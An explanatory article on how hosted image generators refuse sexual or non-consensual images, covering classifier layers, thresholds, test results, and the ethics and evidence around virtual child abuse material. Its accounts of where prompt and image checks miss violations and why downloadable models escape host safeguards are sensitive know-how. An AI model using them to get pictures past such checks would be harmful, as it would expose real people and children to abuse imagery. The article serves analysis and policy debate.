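# Refusal policies for AI-generated pictures of real and imagined people

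## How image generators refuse, and which pictures are in dispute

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, and often from a photograph the user supplies as well. The companies that run these programs refuse some requests, and a refusal policy consists of the written rules about what to refuse and the software and staff that apply them. The two kinds of picture in dispute are sexual pictures in which no real person appears and pictures of identifiable people made without their consent. An identifiable person is a real person whom others can recognise from their face, likeness, name or another distinguishing feature.

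People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). No staff could review them all, so software handles nearly all refusals.

### The path of a request

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague at an office party and asks for a version that shows her in swimwear on a beach. The generator is hosted, meaning it runs on the company's computers and users reach it through an app or website. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a public account of one generator's safeguards, describes what happens to such a request.

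Before the system draws anything, a language model compares the prompt with the company's policy and can refuse the request. Swimwear on a beach is an ordinary subject, so the words alone give little reason to refuse.

Another model then inspects the uploaded photograph. A photograph of an office party is also harmless, so the system checks the photograph and the instruction together for malicious edits. Anything wrong with this request would come from the combination, which removes most of a real woman's clothes in a picture she may not know about.

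Hosts can also check uploads with hash matching, which detects known child sexual abuse material (CSAM, the term that has largely replaced "child pornography"). Software computes a digital fingerprint of a picture and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains that this works even if someone has resized or compressed the file. A newly generated picture won't be on any list, so the host has to rely on software that estimates what it shows.

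If the request gets this far, the generator may still not produce the picture requested, because developers train some models to decline a bad request or to answer it with a harmless picture.

The next check examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the best stage for catching nudity that the user did not explicitly request, but it is poorly suited to detecting missing consent. Software that examined only the result of the office-party request would detect a woman on a beach, but it could not determine from the picture whether she exists or what she agreed to.

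The last layer concerns the user's account. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that trained staff review material only when software has flagged it, and that it bans users who try to make or upload CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The company now also takes a milder step when someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it shows a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, and repeated attempts can lead to closure or a report to the authorities.

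This arrangement developed in stages. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a 2023 generator that already combined the chat model's refusals with classifiers on the prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a generator that could produce photorealistic pictures and transform pictures that users supplied, and it lists these abilities among the sources of new risk. Uploaded photographs are especially important here because they are the easiest way to bring a real person into the picture.

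OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence of how much each layer adds. The company generated 3,112 pictures from prompts it had written to provoke violations, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685, and the image check 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27. Only the image check would have caught 129 of the pictures, and only the prompt check would have caught another 60, so neither layer makes the other redundant.

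OpenAI ran the same prompts through a version of the generator that reasons before it draws, and that the company had trained to turn bad requests into safe pictures. Only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, against 22% for the ordinary version. The two checks caught a smaller share of its rule-breaking pictures, 87.5% against 96.1%, perhaps because the violations that remain after such training are harder to spot. About 99% of attempts ended safely with either version.

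These figures measure agreement with OpenAI's grader on prompts that OpenAI wrote, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary users receive. They also don't report the two disputed cases separately. In the later test of Images 2.5, OpenAI gives one figure for all sexual content. For the main model, 0.52% of the sexual test prompts led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising pictures of real people in a residual category with religious satire and other things, so readers can't work out how often the system fails to block a fabricated nude of a real woman.

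American law forbids making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) even to test a safeguard, and OpenAI says this makes its own protections harder to check.

### Rule, classifier and threshold

A generator's content specification is the written rule for what it should make and what it should refuse. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt or picture is to fall in a forbidden category. For example, Hive's *CSAM Detection*, a commercial product, returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, according to its documentation. The threshold is the score above which the system refuses. A picture that scores 0.7 is allowed if the threshold is 0.8 and refused if it is 0.6, even with the same rule and classifier.

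When a user complains about a refusal, there are three possible faults. The rule may forbid something it should allow. The rule may be fine, but the classifier misread the picture. Or the classifier may have been rightly unsure, and the company chose to refuse in cases of doubt.

A classifier also covers only what its makers built it to cover. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the categories in the general moderation model that OpenAI offers developers. The category for sexual content applies to text and images, but the one for sexual content involving minors applies only to text. OpenAI directs approved organisations to a separate classifier for detecting such content in images.

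In some newer systems, a reasoning model reads the written policy and applies it to each item, instead of learning a category from thousands of labelled examples. The company can then change the rule without retraining the model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI often launches new models under strict policies and adjusts those policies as it learns more. Because the method is slow, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which items the reasoning model will assess. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this arrangement and notes that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks.

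Any of these systems can block a permitted request, which is a false refusal, or produce a forbidden picture, which is a missed violation. Lowering a given classifier's threshold for blocking reduces missed violations but adds false refusals. The likelihood that a refusal is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are in fact forbidden.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden, a base rate of 0.1%. It catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted ones, so it stops 95 forbidden requests and blocks 999 permitted ones. Fewer than one in eleven of those 1,094 refusals are correct. If the base rate were 10%, the same system would stop 9,500 forbidden requests and block 900 permitted ones, and more than nine in ten refusals would be correct.

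A flag alone is therefore weak evidence against a user when violations are rare, so hosts have a person review it before they impose a serious penalty. A better classifier also helps. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI estimated its new CSAM classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be right.

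An average can also hide differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the main signal of the same classifier caught about 61% of abusive test images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap, since other makers of such classifiers publish nothing comparable.

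It can be hard for outsiders to establish that a refusal was a mistake. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for six images under the laxer of the available moderation settings and got only the error message "Your request was rejected by the safety system." The developer believed the filter was stricter in the API than in ChatGPT. The message gave no reason, so it is difficult to say whether the rule, the classifier or the threshold was responsible.

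### Sorting the pictures

Most disputed pictures can be sorted by whether the person is real or imagined, whether they are an adult or a child, whether the picture shows them sexually, and whether it is realistic or plainly a drawing.

| Example | Person | Age | Sexual? | Style | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A portrait of an invented shopkeeper | Imagined | Adult | No | Realistic | Very little |
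| An erotic picture of an invented middle-aged couple | Imagined | Adult | Yes | Realistic | Whether a general-purpose generator should make it |
| A sexual picture that appears to show an invented child | Imagined | Child | Yes | Realistic | What is wrong with it if no child took part |
| A sexual cartoon of a character whose age is unclear | Imagined | Unclear | Yes | Drawing | Whether drawings count, and how to judge age |
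| A caricature of a serving president | Real | Adult | No | Drawing | Where satire ends |
| A president in handcuffs, in the style of a news photograph | Real | Adult | No | Realistic | Deception |
| A fabricated nude of a colleague | Real | Adult | Yes | Realistic | How a host could know whether she agreed |
| A pupil's school portrait altered into a sexual scene | Real | Child | Yes | Realistic | Whether it belongs with photographs of abuse |

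The second, third and fourth rows are wholly synthetic depictions, meaning that a computer made the picture, no real person was photographed for it, and the maker does not intend to show a real person. The third row is also virtual CSAM, which is sexual imagery that appears to show a child but depicts no actual child.

An imagined person has no date of birth, only an apparent age. This is how old the figure looks to observers, who may disagree. A real person has an actual age, though the host may not know it.

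Consent is not one of the four questions because it applies only to real people; an invented shopkeeper can neither agree nor object. The colleague in the seventh row could have agreed to the picture. If she did not, it is a non-consensual intimate image, meaning a nude or sexual picture of an identifiable person, real or fabricated, that someone made or shared without that person's consent. Consent is irrelevant in the last row because a child's agreement would not make a sexual picture acceptable.

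Policies also need to define "sexual". OpenAI defines it as "content meant to arouse sexual excitement" and excludes sex education. This definition allows a medical diagram but leaves it unclear whether the beach picture is allowed.

Realism matters because viewers can mistake a realistic picture for a record of something that happened. A cartoon rarely misleads anyone this way, but it may still fall under the rule. Newsroom America reports that SafetyKit, an early tester of OpenAI's new classifier, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. That detection rate doesn't settle whether the rule should cover drawings.

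The last row of the table covers morphed images, which are innocent pictures of real people altered to show them in a sexual scene. Like a wholly synthetic depiction, a morphed image records no sexual act, so arguments that condemn a photograph for the abuse committed in making it do not apply. But the face belongs to a real person whom classmates or colleagues can recognise, so arguments about humiliation or the loss of control over one's own likeness apply in full. Adults can also be the subjects of morphed images. Nudification tools produce such images automatically by turning a picture of a clothed person into a fabricated nude.

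How a picture was made does not determine whether it is wholly synthetic. A generator can draw a well-known actor from a name alone, without anyone altering a photograph. That picture is not wholly synthetic, because it is meant to show a real person.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost all the checks on a request depend on a company running the model for the user. Some developers instead publish their model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model draws, so anyone with a suitable computer can run the model privately. The host's prompt check, image check and account review are separate from the model and do not come with the download. The developer has no account to suspend and no log to read. If it later decides that the rule was too lax, it cannot change the copies already in circulation.

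Only the measures built into the model stay with its weights. OpenAI says that it removes CSAM from its training data so that a model does not learn to produce it. McDowell (2026) writes in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that Runway, another company with a hosted generator, considers child safety at every level from model development to what users generate. But trained behaviour is only part of the protection, and for sexual pictures apparently the smaller part. In the test of Images 2.5, OpenAI found that about 10% of the sexual prompts ended in a harmless picture from the main model, while the host's checks blocked 89%. For violent prompts, the harmless share was 83%.

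A company that hosts an image generator can refuse to make a picture, but a determined user may get it from another program. Refusing then achieves little if the only aim is to prevent such pictures from existing. But if the company itself does wrong by making a fabricated nude of someone's colleague, it has a reason to refuse even if another program would make it.

So both the written rule and its enforcement depend on what is wrong with each kind of picture. The answer may differ between imagined and real people. The practical question is then how that answer should change the rule, the checks on age, identity and consent, and the score at which a classifier refuses.

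## Whether a sexual picture of an imaginary person can be wrong

Suppose a man who lives alone asks an image generator for a sexual picture of an invented person, looks at it and deletes it. Nobody posed for the picture and nobody else will see it. There is a short argument that he has done nothing wrong:

1. An act is wrong only if it harms or wrongs someone.
2. Making and viewing a wholly synthetic depiction in private harms and wrongs no one.
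3. So making and viewing one in private is not wrong.

The argument resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle. Mill, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is not reason enough. But the principle concerns coercion, so it doesn't establish the first premise. Someone can agree with Mill that the state should leave this man alone and still think he has done something wrong.

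### Harm, offence and welfare

In *Criminalising Fabricated Images of Child Pornography*, the legal scholar Ost applies Mill's harm principle to an English offence that covers drawings and computer-made sexual images of children, including imaginary ones. She accepts that some of these pictures harm real children, for example when a drawing records actual abuse. She also thinks that making and distributing entirely fabricated pictures can spread harmful attitudes towards children, which could justify a ban if harm is understood broadly. But she finds it extremely difficult to justify punishing someone who merely possesses a fabricated picture. She observes that nobody has yet extended the harm principle to cover harm to imaginary beings.

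Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, thought that the law could sometimes prevent serious offence as well as harm. In *Offense to Others* (1985) he asked legislators to weigh the offence against the conduct's value to the person doing it and to society. Some conduct causes what he called profound offence, which people feel just from knowing that it happens, even in private. Sexual pictures of imaginary children surely cause this kind of offence.

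Yet Feinberg didn't think that this "bare knowledge" usually wrongs anyone. A woman who is appalled to learn what a stranger looks at in private is indignant on behalf of her principles, but the stranger has not violated her rights. Feinberg made an exception for members of a group that the conduct insults, as when people meet privately to mock a race. Ost mentions survivors of child abuse as a possible exception, but doubts that most people who take offence share the survivors' reason. This seems too quick, because private racist mockery can wrong the people it is about even if most of the people it disgusts belong to other races. Whether a picture of an imaginary child is about survivors in the same way depends on what the picture means.

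Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, have a different difficulty. Sandin (2004), in *Virtual child pornography and utilitarianism*, starts from the usual objection that producing child pornography harms children, which fails if no child took part. He sees three options for a utilitarian who intuitively thinks virtual CSAM is wrong: give up that intuition, give up utilitarianism, or find a way around the problem. He defends a version of the third.

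A utilitarian who objects to the picture has to point to some effect other than harm to the child depicted, who doesn't exist. Viewers might become more likely to abuse children, or adults might use the pictures to groom them. But viewers also get some satisfaction, and a few might look at pictures instead of committing abuse. These are all factual claims, and so is the assumption that no child was involved, since real victims were involved if the generator learned from photographs of abuse. But evidence can't settle the utilitarian premise that only welfare counts. If a man deletes his picture, nobody can use it for grooming, so the utilitarian verdict depends largely on how the picture affects his later behaviour.

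Even with photographs of real children, the harm done in making them may not be the only wrong. Cavedon (2026) argues in *Carnal Knowledge* that the US Supreme Court misses the central issue by discussing child pornography in terms of harm and economics, and he looks instead to children's rights and privacy. His view may better explain what is wrong with looking at a photograph of a real child, but it makes pictures of imaginary children less comparable, since an imaginary child has no privacy to invade.

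### The gamer's dilemma

If the absence of a victim excuses the man's picture, it should excuse other imaginary wrongs too. Luck (2009) compares two of these in *The gamer's dilemma*. Millions of people play video games in which they direct a character to murder another, and they see nothing wrong with it because nobody dies. Directing a character to abuse an imaginary child also hurts nobody, yet most people find it repugnant. Players therefore have to find a moral difference between the two acts or change their mind about one of them.

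The obvious differences between virtual child abuse and virtual murder do little to explain why the first seems worse. Someone who enjoys virtual child abuse may well be attracted to the real thing, but someone who enjoys virtual murder may also have a taste for real violence. Either game might affect how its players behave. Abuse singles out children, but so would a game about hunting and killing them. Aeon's *Brutality is common in video games, but not sexual violence. Why?* (2018) extends the puzzle to sexual violence in general.

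The puzzle also applies to pictures, but the definition of a virtual act needs adjusting. El Ali, in *A new solution to the gamer's dilemma*, defines a virtual act as something the player does through a character in the game, whereas a person who requests a picture doesn't act through anyone in it. Still, most people would accept a picture of an invented murder victim on the cover of a thriller but reject a sexual picture of an invented child on any cover.

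Some philosophers resolve the dilemma by rejecting one of its premises. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, without relying on damage to the player's moral character or behaviour. A drawback of this view is that it condemns a very common pastime. The paper also distinguishes representations that simulate an act from those that don't. A still picture seems closer to the second kind, so the argument may not apply to image generators at all.

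More recently, philosophers have questioned whether the two reactions are moral judgments. If the revulsion at virtual abuse is not a moral judgment, there is no inconsistency to resolve, but nobody could then cite it as evidence that the pictures are wrong. The debate is still open, and Samuel Ulbricht published a Kantian reply in 2023.

Christopher Bartel tried to solve the dilemma in 2012 by arguing that virtual child abuse is child pornography, which is wrong to consume, whereas virtual murder is not murder. Patridge (2013), in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games*, objects that virtual child abuse is not always pornography. She uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which something is pornography only if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to use it for sexual arousal. A game might show abuse merely to shock its players, and it would then not meet this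 definition.

A picture that someone requests for arousal fits Rea's definition much better than such a game does. But the label "child pornography" doesn't explain what is wrong with the picture, because the usual explanation is the harm to the child who was photographed, and here no child was. Bartel took another explanation from the philosopher Neil Levy.

### Inequality and social meaning

Levy (2002), in *Virtual child pornography*, reviewed the evidence that such material endangers children and found it inconclusive at best. He then offered an argument that doesn't depend on that evidence:

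1. Sexual pictures of children present an unequal relationship as arousing.
2. In a sexist society, material that makes inequality arousing contributes to the subordination of women.
3. So sexual pictures of children contribute to the subordination of women, whether or not a real child appears in them.

The first premise is hard to deny. Patridge supports the second by pointing out that women's oppression often works by treating them as less than fully adult. But the second premise is still a factual claim about influence. A picture that one man sees and deletes can affect women only through him, and the effect of any single picture must be tiny. The premise also covers much advertising, which Patridge suspects is more harmful because it is everywhere and people accept it.

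Her main complaint is that Levy gives the wrong kind of reason. People who find virtual child abuse repugnant are thinking of children, but Levy's argument is about women. The argument would also lose its force in a society that had overcome sexism, though few people would then stop objecting to the pictures. Levy may have found a real harm of this material, but it can't be the main thing wrong with it.

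Patridge's own explanation starts from social meaning. Her main example in *The Incorrigible Social Meaning of Video Game Imagery* (2010) is a cartoon of Barack Obama eating watermelon. American racists used this kind of image for generations to demean Black people, so an American cartoonist can't make it innocent by sincerely intending a compliment. In a country without that history, it might mean nothing in particular. Patridge calls such a meaning "incorrigible", meaning exceedingly difficult to overturn.

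Patridge applies the idea to *Custer's Revenge*, a 1982 game that rewards the player with the rape of a Native American woman. A player who enjoys it and says "it's only a game" may hold no racist or sexist views and may know the relevant history well. She thinks he still shows a fault, because he treats the image as if it had nothing to do with the people it targets, and so fails to show solidarity with them.

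This argument is harder to extend to imaginary children, because Patridge traced incorrigible meanings to long and systematic oppression in 2010 but denied in 2013 that children as a class are oppressed in the way that women are. In the later paper she therefore argues instead that a game about abusing children invites the player to target a character because it is a child, which is also why abusers target real children. In her view, this makes it reasonable to see the game as a reflection of actual abuse, and to refuse to enjoy it for much the same reasons one would refuse to enjoy a photograph of abuse.

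Patridge's reply to Luck is the most convincing. It explains why a game about shooting space aliens seems innocent and one about lynching would not. It also makes children central to the objection to virtual child abuse. However, Patridge shows only that it is reasonable to see the imagery as a reflection of real abuse. To condemn everyone who enjoys it, she would have to show that it is unreasonable to see it any other way. That claim is plausible for a picture whose whole appeal is that its subject is a child, but less so for a cartoon whose characters' ages are unclear.

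### The character of the maker or viewer

Arguments from character come in two versions, which need different evidence. The first is that enjoying simulated abuse makes a person worse. Mark Coeckelbergh, for instance, argues that the problem is doing it repeatedly, as a kind of training. This is a causal claim, and it gives little reason to object to someone who makes only one picture.

On the other version, the enjoyment shows what the person is already like. Patridge asks how we would feel about a friend who came out of a virtual reality suite cheerfully recommending sex with virtual children. She says we would think less of the friend without first considering whether the experience had done any damage.

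Most people would probably share that reaction, but it is a judgment about the friend. Patridge accepts that if virtual abuse were the only way someone could avoid abusing a real child, he ought to choose it, though his need for it would still reveal a serious flaw. So an act can reveal something bad about a person and still be the right thing to do. People also don't choose their sexual attractions, and someone may deserve credit for not acting on a dangerous one with real children.

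The wrong is clearer when someone seeks out a synthetic picture believing it is a photograph of real abuse. He is willing to look at a real victim and avoids doing so only by luck. His position is similar to that of a man whom an English court convicted of attempting a drug offence, although the powder he was carrying turned out to be harmless vegetable matter.

Ost raises a problem with using the law to protect people from corrupting themselves. Someone who draws an obscene picture already had the idea in mind, so the drawing can hardly have corrupted him. The British judge Lord Wilberforce answered a similar point by saying that obscenity law also protects "the less innocent from further corruption". Ost doubts that this further corruption occurs, and doesn't think the law should try to prevent it even if it does.

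### Danaher's argument about robots

Most of these writers ask whether the conduct is wrong, but Danaher, in *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, asks whether a wrong without a victim can be a crime. He considers people who use robots to replicate rape or child abuse, and assumes that the robots feel nothing and that the acts affect no one else. His premises are that the criminal law may properly deal with some immoral conduct that harms no one else, and that these acts are immoral in the relevant way.

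For the first premise, Danaher borrows two versions of legal moralism, the view that immorality can itself be a ground for criminal law. Steven Wall argues that a good life depends on self-respect, and self-respect on good moral character, so a state that cares about people's well-being may also concern itself with their character. Antony Duff would limit criminal law to public wrongs, immoral acts that call for a collective response and public condemnation. Danaher admits to a lot of sympathy with the liberal opponents of both theories and doesn't defend either one, so a reader who rejects both has no reason to accept his conclusion.

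Danaher relies on Patridge for the second premise and adds a point about physical contact. A game player acts through a character on a screen, whereas a robot's user acts in person. He cites an experiment in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head against a table, even though they knew it was fake. He infers that anyone who enjoys abusing a lifelike robot either lacks this resistance or has overcome it.

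A picture involves no such contact, so this part of the argument is much weaker for image generators. The argument from social meaning remains, and it may apply more strongly to the user of a generator than to an ordinary viewer. Danaher notes that a player helps create the scene and so takes some responsibility for its meaning, and the same is true of someone who writes a prompt.

Gert Gooskens argues that we always engage with images in an "as if" spirit, so nobody really intends what they do in an image and ordinary judgments of right and wrong don't apply. Danaher answers that a person who weeps at a painting of a starving child is really weeping, and sexual arousal at a picture is just as real even if the person pictured is imaginary.

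### Adults, drawings and artists

Levy's argument works better for imagined adults than for imagined children. A picture that presents a man's domination of an unwilling woman as exciting bears directly on the position of women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets* describes a related argument by Anne Eaton, who holds that pornography is especially effective at shaping attitudes because it trains people to find inequality arousing. She criticizes only pornography that does this. Her criticism doesn't cover an erotic picture of an invented middle-aged couple who are plainly enjoying themselves, and none of the other arguments gives much reason to condemn it.

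Consent applies only to real people, so a violent picture of an imaginary woman can't be wrong for lack of consent. *Robots rape and representation* raises the same difficulty about robots and asks whether even "simulated rape" is the right description. Danaher addresses this by considering only robots designed to signal refusal. For pictures, the corresponding test is whether the woman appears to refuse. A single image may leave this unclear, and the prompt may be the only other evidence.

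Drawing a scene instead of rendering it realistically makes only a limited difference. *Custer's Revenge* had crude, blocky graphics, but its meaning was still clear. Danaher thinks realism makes a problematic meaning clearer and the enjoyment of it more troubling, so the case against a rough sketch is weaker than the case against a lifelike picture. But a drawing can also have a real victim. Ost mentions photographs of abuse that someone has altered to look like cartoons.

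Artists sometimes use an offensive image to attack the attitude behind it. Patridge allows for this, and expects that almost any successful reuse of the watermelon image in America would be an attack on racism. A work can also contain pornographic scenes without being pornography, and she suggests *A Clockwork Orange* as an example. Much depends on the audience and the setting. Rea gives the example of a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe in *Life* magazine, which most people would have considered pornography if *Hustler* had printed it. A generator has no information about the audience or setting beyond the request, perhaps with a stated purpose that it can't check, and the finished picture can be shared anywhere.

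An adult survivor who draws her own childhood abuse is a special case, because her picture shows a real person. One reason for banning pictures of real abuse is that victims suffer from knowing that strangers are looking at them. That reason has less force when the victim made the picture and decides who sees it. Solidarity with victims should also count in favour of letting her tell her story, though it doesn't follow that the picture has to be sexually explicit.

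### Criticism, refusal and prohibition

Moral criticism needs only a good reason to think that someone acted badly or showed a bad attitude. A criminal ban needs much more justification, because it threatens people with punishment and gives the police a reason to search their homes and devices.

A company may refuse to make a picture on moral grounds that would be too weak or too contested to support a criminal law. Mill worried about the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, but a company that declines doesn't coerce anyone, since the user can still draw the picture. A right to look at pictures in private doesn't include a right to somebody else's help in making them. Ost's doubts about punishment concern possession, but a company that hosts a generator makes and delivers the picture, so it has to answer for its own conduct. The company should still weigh the burden on artists and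 others whose legitimate requests it blocks.

| Argument | Moral criticism | A company's refusal | A criminal ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | If the overall effects are bad | If refusing improves the overall effects | If the gains exceed the costs of enforcement |
| Inequality (Levy) | If the material does help to subordinate women | On the same condition | Only with evidence of a substantial effect, and it would then cover much adult pornography |
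| Social meaning (Patridge) | Yes, of people who enjoy the pictures | Yes, since the company would help to make them | Not without legal moralism |
| Character | Yes, but it depends on the person's motives | Weak, since the company can't see motives | Only if the state may protect people from their own vices |
| Legal moralism (Danaher) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless other considerations outweigh it |

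The disagreement over criminal bans is largely about what the state is for. Al Alosi holds that offensiveness and morality give a stronger basis than the harm principle for banning both the distribution and possession of fictional child pornography. Ost would agree that the harm principle is a poor basis for a ban on possession, but she rejects the alternatives because she doesn't think a liberal state should punish immorality as such. Chatterjee, writing about child sex dolls and robots, takes an intermediate position, proposing offences for fantasy creations with an exception for objects that people make themselves and keep solely for private use.

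Danaher's proposal is milder than his paper's title suggests. He thinks prison would probably be disproportionate and prefers fines, therapy or education. Lawmakers could also target manufacturers instead of users, which would intrude less on people's homes. He also suggests that privacy may matter less now because people have grown used to surveillance. This is less persuasive, because people can put up with a loss of privacy and still be worse off for it.

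He says he would change his mind if robots of this kind reduced real sexual crimes, because that benefit would outweigh the wrong of using them and there would be good reason not to ban them. If the evidence were mixed, as he found it to be for pornography, his moral argument would stand. If pictures of imaginary children led some viewers to abuse real ones, Mill's principle could justify a ban without relying on legal moralism.

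## Whether synthetic material leads to harm to real children

A picture of an imaginary child might lead someone who sees it to abuse a real one. It might also harm children without changing any viewer's behaviour, for example if police waste time searching for a child who doesn't exist. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other. Some people also claim that viewers use such pictures instead of abusing children.

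### Whether viewing leads to abuse

Most of the research concerns men whom police caught with photographs of real children. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The first examined whether men who had committed sexual offences online had previously committed contact offences, meaning sexual offences that involve physical contact with a victim. About 12% of 4,464 men had an official record of a contact offence. In the six studies that asked the men themselves, 55% of 523 admitted to one.

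The second meta-analysis covered 2,630 such men over follow-up periods of 1.5 to 6 years, and 4.6% committed a new sexual offence. Where the records gave the type of offence, 2.0% had committed a new contact offence and 3.4% a new child pornography offence.

The two figures cover different periods, which matters when someone cites the 55% to argue that viewers are dangerous or the 2% to argue that they aren't. The 55% covers a man's whole life up to his arrest, including any abuse he committed before he ever saw such a picture. The 2% covers only a few years after the police found him, when he had good reason to be careful.

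*A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) updated the follow-up research with 30 samples totalling 25,978 people. According to official records, 1.5% committed a new contact offence over about five years. The rate was 0.6% for people whose only known sexual offences involved CSAM, and 8.8% for those who also had a previous contact offence.

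Official records miss many new CSAM offences. In the studies that relied on self-reports, 38.3% of people admitted to one, compared with 4.1% in official records. In the only two studies where participants were asked about new contact offences, the rates were 3.8% and zero after about two and a half years. Those rates are mildly reassuring, but the participants in both studies had volunteered for treatment and may not be typical.

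The US Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, tracked 1,093 people convicted of child pornography offences other than production who left prison or began probation in 2015. Within three years, police had rearrested 4.3% of them for a sex offence. A federal appeals court judged the Commission's findings inconclusive in 2026.

None of these studies can show whether viewing causes abuse, because they don't compare the men with similar men who never viewed the material. Sexual interest in children could lead a man both to view CSAM and to commit abuse. *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* describes a model of this kind by Michael Seto, in which motives such as sexual interest in children combine with traits such as impulsivity to produce offending.

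Men who view CSAM can be far more likely to abuse children than men who don't, even if viewing causes no abuse. Suppose that 500 men in an invented town of 10,000 men are sexually interested in children. Of these 500, 60% view CSAM and 10% abuse a child, and those who view are no more likely to abuse than those who don't. Among the other 9,500 men, 1% view and 0.1% abuse, and again viewers are no more likely to abuse. Then about 7.6% of all viewers are abusers, compared with 0.3% of non-viewers, which makes viewers about 25 times as likely to be abusers.

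Only one of the samples that Baskurt and colleagues used recorded which offence came first for people who had committed both kinds. The samples are also unrepresentative. Police have more CSAM cases than they can investigate and may give priority to men who already have a criminal record, which would make viewers as a group look more dangerous than they are.

The low reoffending rates don't prove that viewing is harmless either. Arrest, supervision and treatment may have stopped some men from going further. Even a very small effect could also harm many children. If a million people viewed such pictures, and viewing led one in a thousand of them to abuse a child they otherwise wouldn't have, at least a thousand children would be abused. Studies of convicted offenders could easily miss an effect of that size.

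Surveys of the general population include men who were never caught. *The Prevalence and Correlates of Child Sexual Offending Behaviours and Attitudes* surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. About 6.0% reported some form of online sexual offending against children, and 4.5% reported sexual contact with a child offline. *Exploring Patterns of Men’s Self-Reported Sexual Behaviours, Feelings, and Interests Towards Children* found that online and contact offending formed partly separate but linked clusters. But surveys that question men only once can't show which behaviour led to the other, and some men will lie.

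Another weakness of this research as evidence about image generators is that nearly all of it is about photographs. Researchers collected most of the samples in the meta-analysis between 2000 and 2010, long before image generators could produce realistic pictures of imaginary children. Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* notes that most tools for assessing an offender's risk assume an identifiable victim, so assessors can't use them on someone whose only offences involve virtual images.

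The evidence on virtual CSAM is mostly anecdotal. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper reports, includes the case of a man who had more than 30,000 images and 600 videos, all of them cartoons or computer-generated. He said he was worried about their effect on him and could see himself committing worse offences. His fear deserves to be taken seriously, but newspapers cover people who end up in court and have little reason to cover someone who looked at the same material and never harmed a child.

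The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to have it removed, states as fact in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that AI-generated material increases the risk of contact offending. That may well be true for some people, but the research supports only the weaker claim that viewers include some dangerous men, and that those who have already abused a child are by far the most likely to do so in future.

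### Whether viewing replaces abuse

The best-known evidence for substitution comes from the Czech Republic. The communist government of Czechoslovakia banned all pornography, and even pictures of naked bodies were rare. After the government fell in November 1989, pornography quickly became easy to buy, and possessing child pornography was not a crime for most of the next two decades.

Police recorded far fewer cases of child sexual abuse immediately after the change. The number then rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998 before falling again. Recorded rapes rose briefly, then returned to their earlier level of roughly 500 to 750 a year. Robbery and non-sexual murder rose sharply over the same period, so the fall in child abuse was not part of a general fall in crime. Supporters of the substitution theory conclude that some men used pornography instead of committing abuse, and some suggest that artificial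 material could serve the same purpose without involving real children.

One objection is that the country also acquired a new government, a new economy and a different police force within a few years of 1989. Recorded abuse had also been falling since the early 1970s, when pornography was still illegal, so something else must have been reducing it. And police figures count reports, which depend on whether victims come forward and whether anyone believes them.

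There are no reliable figures for how much child pornography was in circulation. The best available measures of supply are magazine sales and, later, household internet access, which are a poor guide to what men attracted to children were looking at. The series therefore compares two political eras that differed in more than exposure to child pornography.

Supporters attribute the peaks in the 1990s to a surge in child prostitution and the government's campaign against it. This may be right, but if events unrelated to pornography could push the figures up, they could also have pushed them down. Even if there was a real reduction across the country, pornography could still have made some men more dangerous and a larger number less so.

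Research on fictional material could test the theory more directly. *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* considers how material ranging from written stories to sex dolls might affect its users' sexual and emotional health, and whether it might help prevent abuse. It reports a lack of empirical data and ends with questions for future research. Clinicians therefore lack the evidence to recommend synthetic pictures to a patient, or to tell him that they would certainly make him worse.

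Better evidence would be hard to get. Researchers can't ethically assign people at random to view such pictures. They could follow people who are attracted to children but have never offended, and record what they view over many years. But those who chose to view more might differ from the rest in ways that also affect their risk of offending. Researchers could also compare abuse rates in countries that changed their laws at different times, provided that the police recorded abuse consistently.

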